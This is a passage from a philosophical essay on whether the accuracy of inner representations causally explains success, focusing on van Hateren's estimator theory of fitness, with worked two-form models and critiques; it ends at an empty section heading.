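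Shea accepts that a sceptic can always describe everything inside his machine without mentioning what r stands for, but argues that such a description misses patterns. A teenager playing a game on a phone makes rapid thumb movements that look random to anyone who can't see the screen. The pattern appears only when an observer relates the movements to what is happening in the game. Similarly, a rat reaches food by many routes and with many different limb movements, which all take it to the same place. In a rifle, by contrast, each movement of the trigger leads to one movement of the firing pin and one shot, so saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing.

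These patterns show that content helps to explain success, but Shea remains neutral on whether content is a cause. Content might be like the squareness of Jackson and Pettit's peg, which explains why the peg won't go into a round hole even if only the material of the peg and the hole is causally responsible. To show that content is a cause, someone would have to show that generalizations about it hold under interventions and that the exclusion argument doesn't defeat them.

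### Whether the fit does anything inside the animal

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey complains that cognitive scientists increasingly use the word "representation" for any inner state that has effects. Ramsey sets a more demanding standard, which Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. A theory must describe how a state functions as a representation in the system that contains it, and the state's content must be relevant to how the system uses it. Responding reliably to something is not enough to make a state a representation. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but its job is not to represent them. Ramsey regards states that merely respond reliably as causal mediators, or relay switches.

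This demand arises because an explanation that cites a state's status as a representation is causally redundant if the state's effects do not depend on that status, as Williams (2017) points out in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think internal maps meet the standard because they guide behaviour from within. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the route well and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation, so the next turn depends on what is happening in the device as well as on the street. A rat's place cells can likewise run through possible routes while the rat is asleep or planning, when it isn't responding to those places.

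Critics doubt that this separates maps from simple detectors. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) discusses a cricket with a cell that switches on in response to a bat's ultrasound. The cell fires perhaps fifty times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound is also many times higher in frequency than ordinary noise. A relation between the cell's two states therefore mirrors a relation between the two kinds of sound. The cricket escapes because each state occurs at the right time, so the cell is a structural representation on a loose definition.

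A stricter definition requires the animal to use the relations themselves, as a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map to get from Paris to Berlin. The cricket's cell fails this test because the cricket has no use for the relation between the cell's on and off states. But Artiga suspects that once philosophers add enough conditions to exclude detectors, those conditions provide the explanation and similarity adds little to it. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, goes further and argues that some receptors have every functional feature that philosophers ascribe to structural representations, so if receptors are mere causal mediators, structural representations are too.

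The map's structure is distinct from its similarity to the maze. The structure consists of relations among place cells in the rat's brain, and these relations affect which route the rat chooses. The similarity is not in the brain, and no part of the brain compares the map with the maze. If someone swapped the mazes while the rat was planning, it would plan the same route. The critics are therefore right that the similarity plays no part in the planning, but this is compatible with the claim that it helps determine whether the plan leads to food. Whether that is enough for Ramsey depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that content be relevant to a state's use.

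Ward asks what the standard implies for goals and commands, which Ramsey hardly discusses. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, because it always contributes to the same behaviour. On Ward's view, a state represents an outcome if it helps bring about that outcome through different behaviours in different conditions. The vole's fixed value of 60 might qualify if it sent the vole out to forage on most nights and made it dig up buried seeds when there was snow. A goal state therefore has a role that a trigger lacks, though the goal's fulfilment still comes too late to be a cause.

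### Fit without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the idea that the rat's map is right or wrong about anything. Their "hard problem of content" is that a reliable connection between two things does not make one of them a true or false statement about the other. As Schlicht (2018) explains in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, they hold that simple minds are directed at things in the world, as a whole animal is when it pursues food, but have no content. In their view, content with conditions of truth or accuracy appears only with language and shared symbols.

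This view is compatible with similarity being useful. Segundo Ortin and Hutto accept that animals exploit similarities but argue that the idea works better without representations. They might say that the rat's brain fits the maze as a key fits a lock. If they are right, every entry in the table of maps and mazes stays the same, so the argument still supports the claim that fit causes success. But fitting the maze would not make the brain correct about it, and the argument would not show that *representation* has any effects.

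Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that existing theories of content solve the problem, since satisfactory ones do not rely on reliable connections alone. Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. If they judged language as strictly as they judge simple minds, they would have to conclude that sentences have no content either.

Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* (2018) defends theories that ground content in causal or statistical connections against the attacks of Ramsey, Hutto and Myin. Hutto and Myin object that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world". Rupert answers that scientists may stipulate what a term such as "indicate" means, as Dretske did when he defined indication mathematically, and then find out whether the defined relation helps to explain the data. The relation need not have all the features that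 people ordinarily associate with the word.

For Rupert, a state that is connected to the world in this way becomes a *mental* representation when it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to a system whose parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly because of its connection to the world, for instance by affecting how the animal acts towards the very things it stands for.
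- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, a method of adjusting the connections in an artificial network to reduce its errors.

The rat's map plausibly meets all three, while a tree ring meets none, though it varies with the weather. Rupert's conditions therefore answer the complaint that representations would be everywhere. They give less support to the claim that accuracy has effects of its own. Under the second condition, the connection to the world helps guide behaviour, but a critic can say that on any given occasion it does so only by having already shaped the vehicle.

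Rupert has also objected that Shea ties representation too closely to success, because much of cognitive science isn't about success or failure. Shea replies that many of Rupert's examples fit the account. People with delusions, for instance, struggle partly because they misrepresent the world. In other cases, such as the effects of a brain lesion, Shea thinks the explanation lies in properties of the vehicle rather than its content.

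### Whether the claim is trivial

If success means acting in a way that suits the world, then success is a relation between an animal and its surroundings. Accuracy is another such relation, so it would be unsurprising that accuracy explains success. In an extreme version, success just means ending up where the animal's map places the food, and an accurate map guarantees this more or less by definition.

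Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a related worry about theories on which a state is correct whenever the resulting behaviour has the conditions it needs to succeed. On such a theory, saying that an animal succeeded because its state was correct is like saying that a pill put someone to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". Shea thinks that even these explanations are not quite empty, but that they become more substantial if the state must also correlate or correspond with the condition it represents. The correlation or correspondence gives a reason, independent of the outcome, to expect the condition to hold.

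A rat's success can be measured independently of its map's accuracy. Before the rat takes a step, experimenters could record its place cells, measure the maze, and calculate how well the two match. They could then measure success in grams of food eaten, without referring to the map. The prediction that rats with more accurate maps eat more could turn out false, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect it to fail when a map becomes too detailed.

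Finding food also changes a rat physically. The rat gains weight, and the reward strengthens the connections that made it turn left. The rat in the mirror-image maze finds nothing and may change its map. By the next day, the two rats' brains, which began identical, are different, and the rats turn different ways at the junction. Accuracy may therefore affect later turns even though it did not affect the first.

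Shea's machine shows how simple this process can be. Suppose its battery needs recharging, and there is a power source at 8. The value of t changes at random from time to time, sending the machine to a new place. When it happens to reach the power source, recharging fixes t at its current value. Afterwards the machine keeps returning to 8, because an earlier arrival there changed its internal state.

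Without consequences like these, what counts as success may be arbitrary. Shea imagines two macaques that form by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. When they form, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. The difference begins when one gets grapes, and eating them helps keep it alive and reinforces its way of reaching.

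So the claim about success is not trivial. But the reply does not rule out the earlier rival explanation, which credits the map and the maze together rather than the fit between them. The first rat got the food because it had that map in that maze, and the food then changed its brain. Someone who prefers the rival explanation can account for every later change in the brain in the same way.

### Errors that the animal can detect

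In these examples, the animal itself need not detect that anything was wrong. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, like Miłkowski, holds that it must be able to detect its own errors. On Bickhard's view, a system that can't do so doesn't represent anything. Bielecka and Marcinów (2017) explain this requirement, which Bickhard calls *system-detectable error*, in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*. On his account, an organism has to keep working to stay alive, and a process in it has a function if it contributes to the organism's stability. Representations contribute to stability by anticipating the results of possible actions, and the organism can check these anticipations against what happens.

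A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move, which are usually flies. Bickhard wants the frog itself, and not only an observer who knows about flies, to be able to detect the mistake when it flicks at a drifting seed. On his account, the frog's state anticipates that flicking its tongue will lead to eating. If the tongue comes back empty, the anticipation has failed, and the frog can try again or turn away. The mismatch then affects what the frog does within a second, before the frog goes hungry.

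But if the frog swallows a lead pellet that feels just like a fly, the result matches what it anticipated, so it has no error to detect. One option is to say that the frog was right, and that its state stood only for something it could catch and swallow. That makes the content very thin and leaves out nourishment, which is why catching flies matters to a frog. The other option is to extend the check to the gut, which gets no nourishment from lead, but the frog would then have to trace the lack of nourishment to one flick of the tongue among many.

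The check compares the frog's anticipation with a signal from its mouth, and both are inside the frog. If its tongue were numb, there could be no signal even with a fly on it. If the signal has to represent the fly correctly, it seems to need a check of its own, and so on. Bickhard can avoid this regress by treating the signal as a physical effect that changes what the frog does next, rather than as another representation. The immediate cause of the correction is then a difference between two internal states, which usually, but not always, accompanies a mismatch between what the frog anticipates and what happens in the world.

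Bielecka and Marcinów raise a different problem, which is that some minds can't detect the errors that matter most to them. People with delusions hold on to them despite overwhelming evidence, and they argue that other animals may have similar disorders. They describe Gus, a polar bear in the Central Park Zoo, who swam in figures of eight for 80 per cent of his waking hours until keepers gave him barrels to play with. Such behaviour may reduce anxiety and so have a function in Bickhard's sense, even when it keeps an animal from eating. If the animal can't detect what has gone wrong, Bickhard's account implies that it isn't misrepresenting anything.

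They propose keeping Bickhard's requirement but adding Millikan's historical notion of function, so that a mechanism can misrepresent by failing to do what it evolved to do. This allows for errors that a particular animal can't detect, but what counts as an error then depends partly on the animal's ancestors. The effect of inaccuracy on success doesn't depend on either condition. The vole whose gauge is stuck at 90 will starve whether or not its brain registers the error.

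## An estimate of one's own fitness as a cause

The vole's gauge directly controls when it forages. In van Hateren's theory, an organism's internal estimate of its own fitness affects only how quickly the organism changes at random, and doesn't make it forage or do anything else in particular. Van Hateren argues that in such an organism the accuracy of the estimate is a cause of later fitness.

The estimate also covers much more than a store of fat. From here on, f stands for *fitness*, an individual's current propensity to survive and reproduce. Van Hateren's f belongs to one organism at one moment, though biologists often use "fitness" for the number of offspring an organism actually has, or for the average success of a trait. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) gives the example of a famine, in which an organism's fitness falls and may reach zero if the organism dies, but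 rises again if it survives and conditions improve. Two voles with the same fitness can leave different numbers of young because one is luckier.

### Lingering where the estimate is high

Van Hateren (2021), in *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence*, builds the mechanism from four assumptions:

1. Everything that affects the organism's fitness, inside it and around it, makes up a process F, whose outcome is f.
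2. The organism contains another process, X, with an output x that varies over time.
3. The organism changes at random at a rate R, which is high when x is low and low when x is high.
4. X has evolved so that x estimates f. The accuracy of the estimate is C.

The organism's *form* consists of all its features that affect fitness, including its habits. Random changes move it from one form to another in no particular direction. But it leaves forms with low x quickly and forms with high x slowly, so over time it spends more of its life in forms with high x. Van Hateren compares this to ink in water with warm and cold regions. The particles move faster where the water is warm, so they collect where it is cold, although nothing pulls them there.

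This lingering happens whatever x stands for. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, simulates a population in which every fourth hereditary type is slightly larger than the others and mutates much less. Size makes no difference to fitness, but after ten lifetimes the population is concentrated in the larger types.

Fitness matters only because of the fourth assumption. If x matches f, the organism lingers mostly at forms with high fitness, so its average fitness rises. The rise is gradual because it depends on many random changes. Van Hateren calls the result "fitness-to-be", or later fitness, to distinguish it from the fitness that x is estimating now.

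The rate of change could depend on x through ordinary biological processes. Cells correct errors in copied DNA, and nervous systems average out noise, so a process that relaxed these controls when x was low would increase variability. The changes could be inherited and build up over generations, or they could affect behaviour within one lifetime. A vole with a low x might start to vary where it looks for food and when it goes out.

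An organism usually meets a familiar problem with a response that it has inherited or learned, such as switching to another food. Van Hateren's mechanism is meant for problems that have no ready response. The organism then cannot tell which change would help, but x can still regulate how large the changes are. A large random change will probably make things worse for an organism that is doing well, but it may be worth the risk for one that is likely to die as it is, even if the change is unlikely to help.

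### Two forms and two rates

A system with only two forms is enough to show how this works. Form A has a fitness of 2 and form B has a fitness of 1. The system switches form at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time where x is high and 0.5 where x is low. Suppose first that x tracks f, so that it is high at A and low at B. In the long run the system must leave A as often as it leaves B, since every departure from one is an arrival at the other. If p is the share of its time that it spends at A, then

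0.1p = 0.5(1 − p), so p = 5/6.

Its average fitness is (5/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 1), or about 1.83. If the two rates are equal, the system spends half its time at each form and averages 1.5. If x is instead high at B and low at A, the system spends a sixth of its time at A and averages about 1.17.

Accuracy can also vary by degrees. Suppose x is right for a fraction a of the time, with errors that come and go much faster than the system changes form. The rate of leaving A is then 0.5 − 0.4a and the rate of leaving B is 0.1 + 0.4a, which gives

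average fitness = 7/6 + 2a/3.

When a is 0.5, x carries no information about f and the average is 1.5. Each additional ten percentage points of accuracy raises the average by about 0.07.

The same reasoning extends to any number of forms, N. Let pᵢ be the share of time the system spends at form i, and fᵢ the fitness of that form. Average fitness is the sum of all the products pᵢfᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so their plain mean is 1/N. Writing f̄ for the plain mean of the fitnesses, the covariance between share of time and fitness is

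Cov(p, f) = (1/N) Σpᵢfᵢ − (1/N) f̄.

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives

average fitness = f̄ + N × Cov(p, f).

In the two-form case with an accurate x, the covariance is 1/6, so average fitness is 1.5 + 2/6, or 1.83 as before. The random changes alter how long the system stays at each form but not the form's fitness, so they raise average fitness only if the system stays longer at the fitter forms.

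The formula also shows that x does not have to be close to f in value. In the two-form system, an x always twice as large as f would work just as well, as long as it still counted as high at A and low at B. Van Hateren defines C more strictly, as a match in value as well as in how x and f vary.

Expected fitness rises with a delay after x starts to track f. If the system has been spending equal time at A and B, expected fitness is still 1.5 when tracking starts, about 1.65 after one unit of time, and about 1.82 after five.

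### Why van Hateren counts the match as a cause

Van Hateren's main argument uses the intervention test, by which C is a cause of later fitness if changing C changes later fitness. Someone could change C by altering X, F, or something in the environment that affects the two differently. Van Hateren compares X to a computer simulation of the weather. A better program improves the forecast without changing the weather, and improving X likewise does not in itself change f. But unlike the forecast, x also controls the rate of random change, so a better estimate gradually leads to higher fitness.

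One objection is that the real cause is X, acting through x. Van Hateren replies that C depends on f as well. Suppose the environment changes so that form A has a fitness of 1 and form B has a fitness of 2, while X stays the same. The system still lingers at A, but its average fitness is now 1.17 instead of 1.83. If X then changes so that x is high at B, the average returns to 1.83 because x matches f again, even though both X and the environment have changed. Reversing the rat's map and its maze together had the same result.

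Van Hateren calls the match and the physical process *complementary* causes, because neither raises fitness alone. The two-form system has the following averages:

| | x matches f | x is unrelated to f |
|---|---|---|
| x controls the rate of change | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| the rate of change is fixed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fitness rises only when x both controls the rate and is related to f. If x controls the rate but is unrelated to f, the system lingers at forms that are no fitter than the rest. If x controls nothing, the system does not linger at any form, even when x matches f perfectly.

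This is why van Hateren thinks the theory avoids both epiphenomenalism and overdetermination. Changing C changes later fitness, so C is not epiphenomenal. Later fitness depends on both C and the physical process, as a conviction depends on the votes of both jurors, so it is not overdetermined.

Van Hateren adds that C also counts as a cause on a counterfactual account, because there would have been no gain if x had been unrelated to f, and on a mechanistic account, because a mechanism leads from the match between x and f to the gain. An energy-transfer account is harder to satisfy. Van Hateren suggests that what passes from C to later fitness would have to be something statistical, such as entropy or information, but leaves the question open.

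The table supports the claim that the match and the control of R are both necessary, but it does not settle whether the match is anything more than x and f having their particular values. Van Hateren thinks it is, and concludes that C is a strongly emergent cause and that physical closure is false.

### How much randomness is best

Van Hateren (2015), in *Causal non-locality can arise from constrained replication*, asks how variability should depend on how well a system is doing. In the model, systems make copies of themselves at a growth rate k, which is highest when a system's state matches a changing environment. Each system's state takes a random walk, with a variance σ² that may differ from place to place. Resources limit the total number of systems, so growth rates average out at about zero, and the types that last are those that recover quickly when k falls. The best variance therefore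 makes k rise as fast as possible, without adding so much noise that the type dies out. Van Hateren's solution is

σ² = g e^(−bk),

where g and b are positive constants. In a worked example, the variance ranges from about 25 where systems fail to replicate to less than 0.001 where they match the environment perfectly.

The exact exponential form is open to doubt because Van Hateren finds the best growth curve for a given variance and then inverts the result, which is a different problem from finding the best variance for a given growth curve. But there is a simpler reason to expect variance to fall as growth rises. Random steps lower growth on average near the peak of the growth curve, where it bends downwards, and raise it far from the peak, where the curve bends upwards.

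A system cannot directly measure its own growth rate, k, which depends on many things outside it. The best it can do is vary according to an internal estimate of k. Van Hateren expects systems with better estimates to gradually take over the population, though small errors should do little harm.

### Populations in competition

The simulations in *Active causation and the origin of meaning* test whether evolution would favour such a mechanism. Each organism has a hereditary type, h, which is a number. The environment is also a number, E, which wanders unpredictably on timescales both shorter and longer than a lifetime. Fitness is the expected number of offspring per lifetime:

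f = 3 × exp(−(h − E)²/50) × exp(−N/10,000),

where N is now the total number of organisms. An organism does best when its type is close to E, and all organisms do worse as the population grows.

Offspring differ from their parents by random amounts with a standard deviation s. In one population s is fixed. In the other it depends on x:

s = 3.6/(x + 0.1).

With x at 1.7, s is 2. With x at zero, it is 36.

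Van Hateren ran 100 contests between two such populations, with the fixed value of s ranging from 0.5 to 3.5, and compared their numbers after 300 and 600 lifetimes. The population with adjustable variability did better in every contest, and its rival gradually declined toward extinction. The range included a fixed value of 2, which earlier runs had shown to be close to the best, so the result was not due to a badly chosen fixed value.

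Two other versions had similar results. In one, organisms could also change their behaviour, with each behaviour lasting about a twenty-fifth of a lifetime. In the other, the organisms simulated the consequences of possible behaviours before choosing one.

For simplicity, van Hateren set x equal to f in all these contests. Moderate errors, such as misjudging the maximum possible fitness by 10 per cent or the distance between h and E by one unit, made little difference. The simulations are therefore good evidence that, in this model, adjusting variability with an accurate estimate beats a fixed rate. They are weaker evidence about C itself, because they did not compare estimates over a wide range of accuracy. The model also leaves out the energy and materials a real organism would need to run X.

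Van Hateren also looked for the influence of x in the history of single lineages. For each hereditary change, the simulation calculated its probability if x controlled s and divided that by its probability if s was fixed. The ratio for one step is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply over successive steps. If s is really 4 and the rival hypothesis fixes it at 2, twenty steps typically favour the true hypothesis by about ten million to one. This shows that x shaped the lineage's path. However, the ratio would also grow if x controlled s but had no connection with fitness, so it is not evidence that the accuracy of x had an effect.

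### A process that nobody has found

Van Hateren acknowledges that nobody has identified an X process in any organism, and presents the mechanism as a proof that such a process is feasible rather than as a model of any known organism.

Some parts of an X process exist in nature. Cells under stress from toxins or a lack of nutrients often mutate faster, which produces many offspring that cannot survive but also raises the chance of one that can. But a starving cell might be responding to starvation alone. An X process would have to combine many such signals into an estimate of overall fitness and use that estimate to adjust the organism's variability.

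Van Hateren's *A theory of consciousness* (2019) points to the large brain systems that evaluate what is good or bad for an animal's body, and to the role of predicted reward in changing neural circuits. If part of this activity belongs to X, the animal's internal estimate of its own fitness, behaviour should vary less when the brain values the animal's situation more highly. Experimenters could look for that pattern, although an animal might also vary its behaviour more when rewards are poor without estimating its fitness.

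Van Hateren argues that researchers are unlikely to find X, an organism's internal estimate of its own fitness, by accident, because it would be spread through the whole organism and would only change the amount of randomness in processes that otherwise look deterministic. They would need to know what they were looking for and design experiments to find it. This may well explain the lack of direct evidence, but the theory still rests mostly on its models.

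### From an estimate to goals and functions

Van Hateren (2015), in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*, takes an organism's overall goal to be high x, where x is its internal estimate of its own fitness. The structure of X, the process that produces this estimate, determines where the organism changes slowly, so its behaviour tends towards high x even though each change is random. Van Hateren regards this mixture of unpredictability and direction as an elementary form of agency.

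Unlike the vole's fixed value of 60, this goal does not require anything in the organism to represent a state that it should reach. The present structure of X is enough to affect how the organism changes. More specific aims, such as finding food or avoiding danger, are sub-goals that correspond to parts of X.

Van Hateren says that high x would be a goal whatever x represented, even if x were inaccurate. In the population that became concentrated at the larger types, being large was in effect an arbitrary goal. Such a goal would not last in nature, because organisms would spend resources on it without becoming fitter. C therefore explains why a goal survives evolution, but not what makes it a goal.

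A sceptic might object that, by this standard, ink has the goal of being in cold water. Van Hateren can reply that the water sets the ink's speed, whereas an organism contains the process that sets its own rate of change. That difference is real, but it is less clear whether it is enough to turn a statistical tendency into a goal.

The step from goals to norms is more doubtful. Van Hateren equates the value an organism attaches to high x with the strength of its tendency towards high x, and concludes that high x is good from the organism's own point of view. Van Hateren also criticizes theories that base norms on self-maintenance, because they assume that existing is better than not existing. A similar objection applies to van Hateren's own account, since the mechanism makes high x likely but leaves open why that makes it good. Equating value with the strength of a tendency seems to define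 a norm rather than derive one.

Functions come from the parts of X. On van Hateren's provisional definition, a trait has a function if and only if X monitors how well the trait is working. The heart's function is to pump blood because better pumping raises x. A failing heart keeps this function as long as X still monitors it. Unlike selected-effects theories, this definition depends only on how the organism works now.

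Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, provides an example of what monitoring would add to ordinary regulation. If a chemical stops an animal's haemoglobin from working properly, the animal breathes faster, which is a standard and largely deterministic response. If X uses oxygen levels in its estimate, x also falls, and the animal's behaviour becomes more variable through random changes that need not involve haemoglobin. The animal may eventually find a less energetic way of life that it can sustain with less oxygen. Its x then rises, its behaviour varies less, and it keeps the new habits.

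A trait that helps an animal survive has no function in this strict sense if X does not monitor it. Nobody has found X, so nobody can yet check whether the heart has such a function. In the meantime, van Hateren suggests reasoning from evolution that X probably monitors whatever matters most to fitness, because an estimate that left it out would be worse.

### What the estimate is about

If x correlates with f, then f correlates with x, but a thought can be about a tree without the tree being about the thought. Van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, tries to explain this one-sidedness through the different roles of x and f. When x comes to match f, x gains an effect on later fitness. Nothing comparable happens to f, which measures the organism's prospects whether or not the organism contains an X. Van Hateren concludes that x is about f but f is not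 about x.

This is only a minimal kind of aboutness. The estimate can be inaccurate, but it is always about something that exists, because every living organism has some fitness. To get richer content, van Hateren divides X into parts that estimate parts of F. A bacterium might have a part of X that responds to glucose and estimates how much glucose contributes to its fitness. This division is useful because evolution or learning can adjust one part of X when the corresponding aspect of the environment changes, without altering the other parts.

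Parts of X can be wrong in more ways than x can. One part may respond to a bush as if it were a predator, and another may correspond to nothing real. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, a simple causal theory might imply that the person's idea of a horse stands for both horses and cows in the dark. Van Hateren avoids this by deriving the content of each part from its role in X as a whole, which one mistake doesn't change. This requires some fact about which part of F each part of X estimates. Van Hateren says that X determines how F divides into parts, within limits set by real patterns in the world. The theory doesn't fully explain how those patterns determine what a particular part of X estimates.

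The theory also differs from Dretske's on Swampman. In Davidson's surroundings, Swampman would have the same X and F as Davidson, so its states would be about the same things. Van Hateren also rejects externalism about content. If nobody in a community can tell water from a substance that behaves just like it, the difference does not affect what they mean by "water". Accuracy still depends on the surroundings, because f does.

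### Communication and consciousness

Later work extends the theory to groups. An organism's fitness may depend on help from others, in which case its estimate must include that help. In simulations that van Hateren describes, organisms that help others with a similar form can outcompete organisms that help only their relatives. The similarity may be in behaviour rather than genes. Van Hateren suggests that a shared language could keep such groups together, and that it also allows parts of X to be about abstract things, such as the number π.

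The theory of consciousness starts from two equations, f = Fw and x = Xu, where w is everything in the world that affects the organism's fitness and u is the much smaller part that its senses can reach. To communicate part of its estimate, an organism has to turn it back into something like the sensory input that produced it. A receiver with a similar X can then form a similar estimate. Van Hateren proposes that in mammals a feedback loop between the thalamus and the cortex performs this inversion, and that an individual experiences the inverted estimate as consciousness. These further conjectures depend on X, so they aren't independent reasons to believe that X exists.

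*Solutions to some philosophical problems of consciousness* (van Hateren, 2021) applies the theory to a thought experiment in which a billion people simulate a brain by following instructions. According to the theory, the simulation would not be conscious, because the people do not survive and reproduce as a single unit and so have no fitness to estimate. A silicon copy of a brain would not be conscious either, for the same reason, if it could neither die nor reproduce. An updated version of the paper is a chapter in a 2022 book, *The estimator theory of life and mind*. *Publications by Hans van Hateren* lists nothing later on the theory.

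## Whether the fitness argument shows that a relation is a cause

Van Hateren's argument about C, the accuracy of the estimate x, combines three claims of increasing strength:

- Accuracy makes a difference. If x tracked f better, the organism would tend to reach a higher fitness later on.
- Accuracy is a cause over and above x and f. A full account of x and f together would leave out something that contributes to later fitness.
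- The causal power of accuracy is strongly emergent. The physical parts and their interactions do not fix it, so physical closure is false.

Few replies to the argument have been published. In *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, Kesić (2026) adopts the theory's account of strongly emergent consciousness without examining the argument behind it. Most objections must therefore come from the general literature on causation and emergence, or from working through the model.

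### When a better estimate helps

In the two-form system, each extra ten percentage points of accuracy raised average fitness by about 0.07. Accuracy therefore makes a difference in that system, but only because the fitness of each form stays the same for long enough.

Suppose that the environment keeps swapping the fitnesses of forms A and B, at a rate s, and that x follows every swap without error. Let q be the chance that the system is currently at the fitter form. It leaves the fitter form at a rate of 0.1 and the less fit one at 0.5, and each swap turns one into the other. In the long run, then,

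(0.1 + s)q = (0.5 + s)(1 − q), so q = (0.5 + s)/(0.6 + 2s).

Average fitness is 1 + q. Without swaps it is 1.83, as before. It falls to 1.75 when s is 0.1, to 1.58 when s is 1, and to 1.51 when s is 10, although x is perfectly accurate throughout. A system that visited both forms equally would average 1.5. An organism therefore gains almost nothing from estimating its prospects correctly if they change much faster than it can change itself. Van Hateren allows for this by saying that the effect of C depends on the statistics of the environment, potentially far into the future.

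The argument may also seem circular, because C is partly a fact about fitness and its supposed effect is fitness too. Van Hateren answers that accuracy slowly affects fitness, but fitness does not normally affect accuracy. This removes the causal loop but leaves a problem about timing. If C is the match between x and f over a whole year, it consists partly of the organism's fitness during that year, so it can't be a cause of that fitness. One remedy is to measure C in January and fitness in December. Another is to define C by the value x would have for each form the organism might take. Either way, C is distinct enough from later fitness to be a possible cause of it.

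### Changing a match without changing its terms

C is a function of x and f, so nobody can change C while holding x and f fixed at every form. Woodward's original conditions therefore rule out any intervention on C, for much the same reason that Baumgartner gave for the goal and its realizer. Woodward's revised test allows an intervention on C that also changes x or f, but such an experiment can't show whether the effect is due to C or to x and f together.

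Van Hateren replies that X and F are physically separate processes. Someone can disturb either one alone, or both in ways that cancel out. When the disturbances cancel out, C stays the same and, according to van Hateren, so does later fitness. Van Hateren concludes that a change can affect later fitness only through C. The reply shows that C is a better candidate for a cause than the goal state G, since nobody could vary G while keeping its realizer fixed. But whether every effect runs through C depends on how one measures C.

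Suppose that x, like f, is 2 at form A and 1 at form B, and that any reading above 1.5 counts as high. The "gain" is the system's average fitness minus the average it would have if it spent equal time at both forms.

| System | Does x rank A above B, as f does? | Average gap between x and f | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is 2 and 1, x is 2 and 1 | yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| f doubles to 4 and 2, x stays at 2 and 1 | yes | 1.5 | 0.67 |
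| f and x both double to 4 and 2 | yes | 0 | 0 |

When only f doubles, the system still spends five-sixths of its time at A, so it averages 3.67 instead of 3. When x doubles as well, both readings are above the cut-off of 1.5, so the system leaves both forms slowly and stays no longer at one than at the other.

If C is the accuracy of the ranking, it is the same in all three rows, but the gain doubles in one row and falls to zero in another. The results are even stranger under van Hateren's stricter definition, which also requires x to be close to f in value. The largest gain then occurs with the worst estimate, and a perfect estimate can produce no gain.

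A defender might point out that doubling every fitness also doubles what the system would get without tracking, so the gain is 22 per cent in both of the first two rows. But if only B's fitness changes, from 1 to 0.5, and x stays the same, the ranking is still right and the gain rises to 40 per cent.

The reason is that the gain is a product:

gain = (p − ½)(f_A − f_B),

where p is the share of time that the system spends at A, and f_A and f_B are the fitnesses of the two forms. The first factor depends on x, through the rates of change, and the other depends only on f. Getting the ranking right ensures that both factors have the same sign, so that the system gains rather than loses. It does not settle how large they are. One could instead define C as the covariance between share of time and fitness, which does fix the size of the gain. But that covariance is just the gain divided by the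 number of forms, so it would be no discovery that raising it raises fitness.

Closeness in value may matter more in a richer model, where R varies smoothly with x and an organism that overestimates its fitness changes too little. In the paper on consciousness, van Hateren also claims, more cautiously, that accuracy is a cause of later fitness, "though, of course, not the only one". The two-form system supports this claim, but not the claim that every effect runs through C.

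### Difference scores

Statisticians face a similar problem with *difference scores*, which are variables made by subtracting one measurement from another. A difference score can seem to have an effect that actually comes from just one of the measurements.

Suppose that every vole in a field has a gauge that is stuck at 50 and connected to nothing, and that voles with low reserves die. The gauge reading minus the reserves, x − f, is 30 for a vole with reserves of 20 and −30 for a vole with reserves of 80. This difference predicts which voles die, but the reserves alone account for the deaths.

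The standard remedy is to let the two measurements have separate effects. If an outcome Y depends only on the difference, then

Y = α + β(x − f) = α + βx − βf,

so x and f must have equal and opposite effects. Experimenters who set the disconnected gauges to various values would find that x has no effect, which refutes the idea that the difference matters. Accuracy requires a slightly different test, because overestimates and underestimates are both errors. If the outcome depends on the squared gap, then it depends on

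(x − f)² = x² − 2xf + f².

The outcome must then depend on the product of x and f, with a weight twice as large as that of each square and opposite in sign. Experimenters can test this by varying x and f independently.

Two water tanks joined by a pipe near the bottom pass the test for a simple difference. Water flows from the fuller tank to the emptier one at a rate that depends only on the difference between their levels, so levels of 4 and 3 metres produce the same flow as levels of 3 and 2. We can reasonably call the difference the cause of the flow, even though it is a relation between two values. But nobody supposes that the difference pushes the water in addition to the pressures at the two ends of the pipe.

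The match between the rankings in the two-form system is similar. If x ranks A first, the system averages 1.83 when A is fitter and 1.17 when B is, or 1.5 overall. If x ranks B first, the two figures swap and the overall average is still 1.5. So the ranking by x has no effect on average, and neither does the ranking by f. The whole effect comes from their combination, so the match is not equivalent to either ranking alone. However, the two rankings together already determine the outcome, so adding a variable for the match can't improve the prediction.

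A program for the two-form system would need rules that set x and f at each form, a rule that sets R from x, and a source of random changes. It would not need to calculate C for the gain to appear.

*Reconciling emergences*, a formal work on emergence, draws the same distinction between the parts separately and the parts together. It proposes that a feature of a whole system shows causal emergence of order k if it carries information about the system's future beyond what groups of k parts provide when considered separately. By a test of this kind, a match between two parts could be emergent at order one, since it can be informative when neither part is, but not at order two, because the two parts together determine it.

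*Ontological novelty and emergence* makes a related point about a lawnmower. A lawnmower can mow grass although its spark plugs can't, but it can do nothing that its parts can't do when they are organised and interacting. The match between x and f seems to be novel in the same limited way. It has an effect that neither x nor f has alone, but no effect that x and f don't have together as parts of one system.

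### Weak and strong emergence

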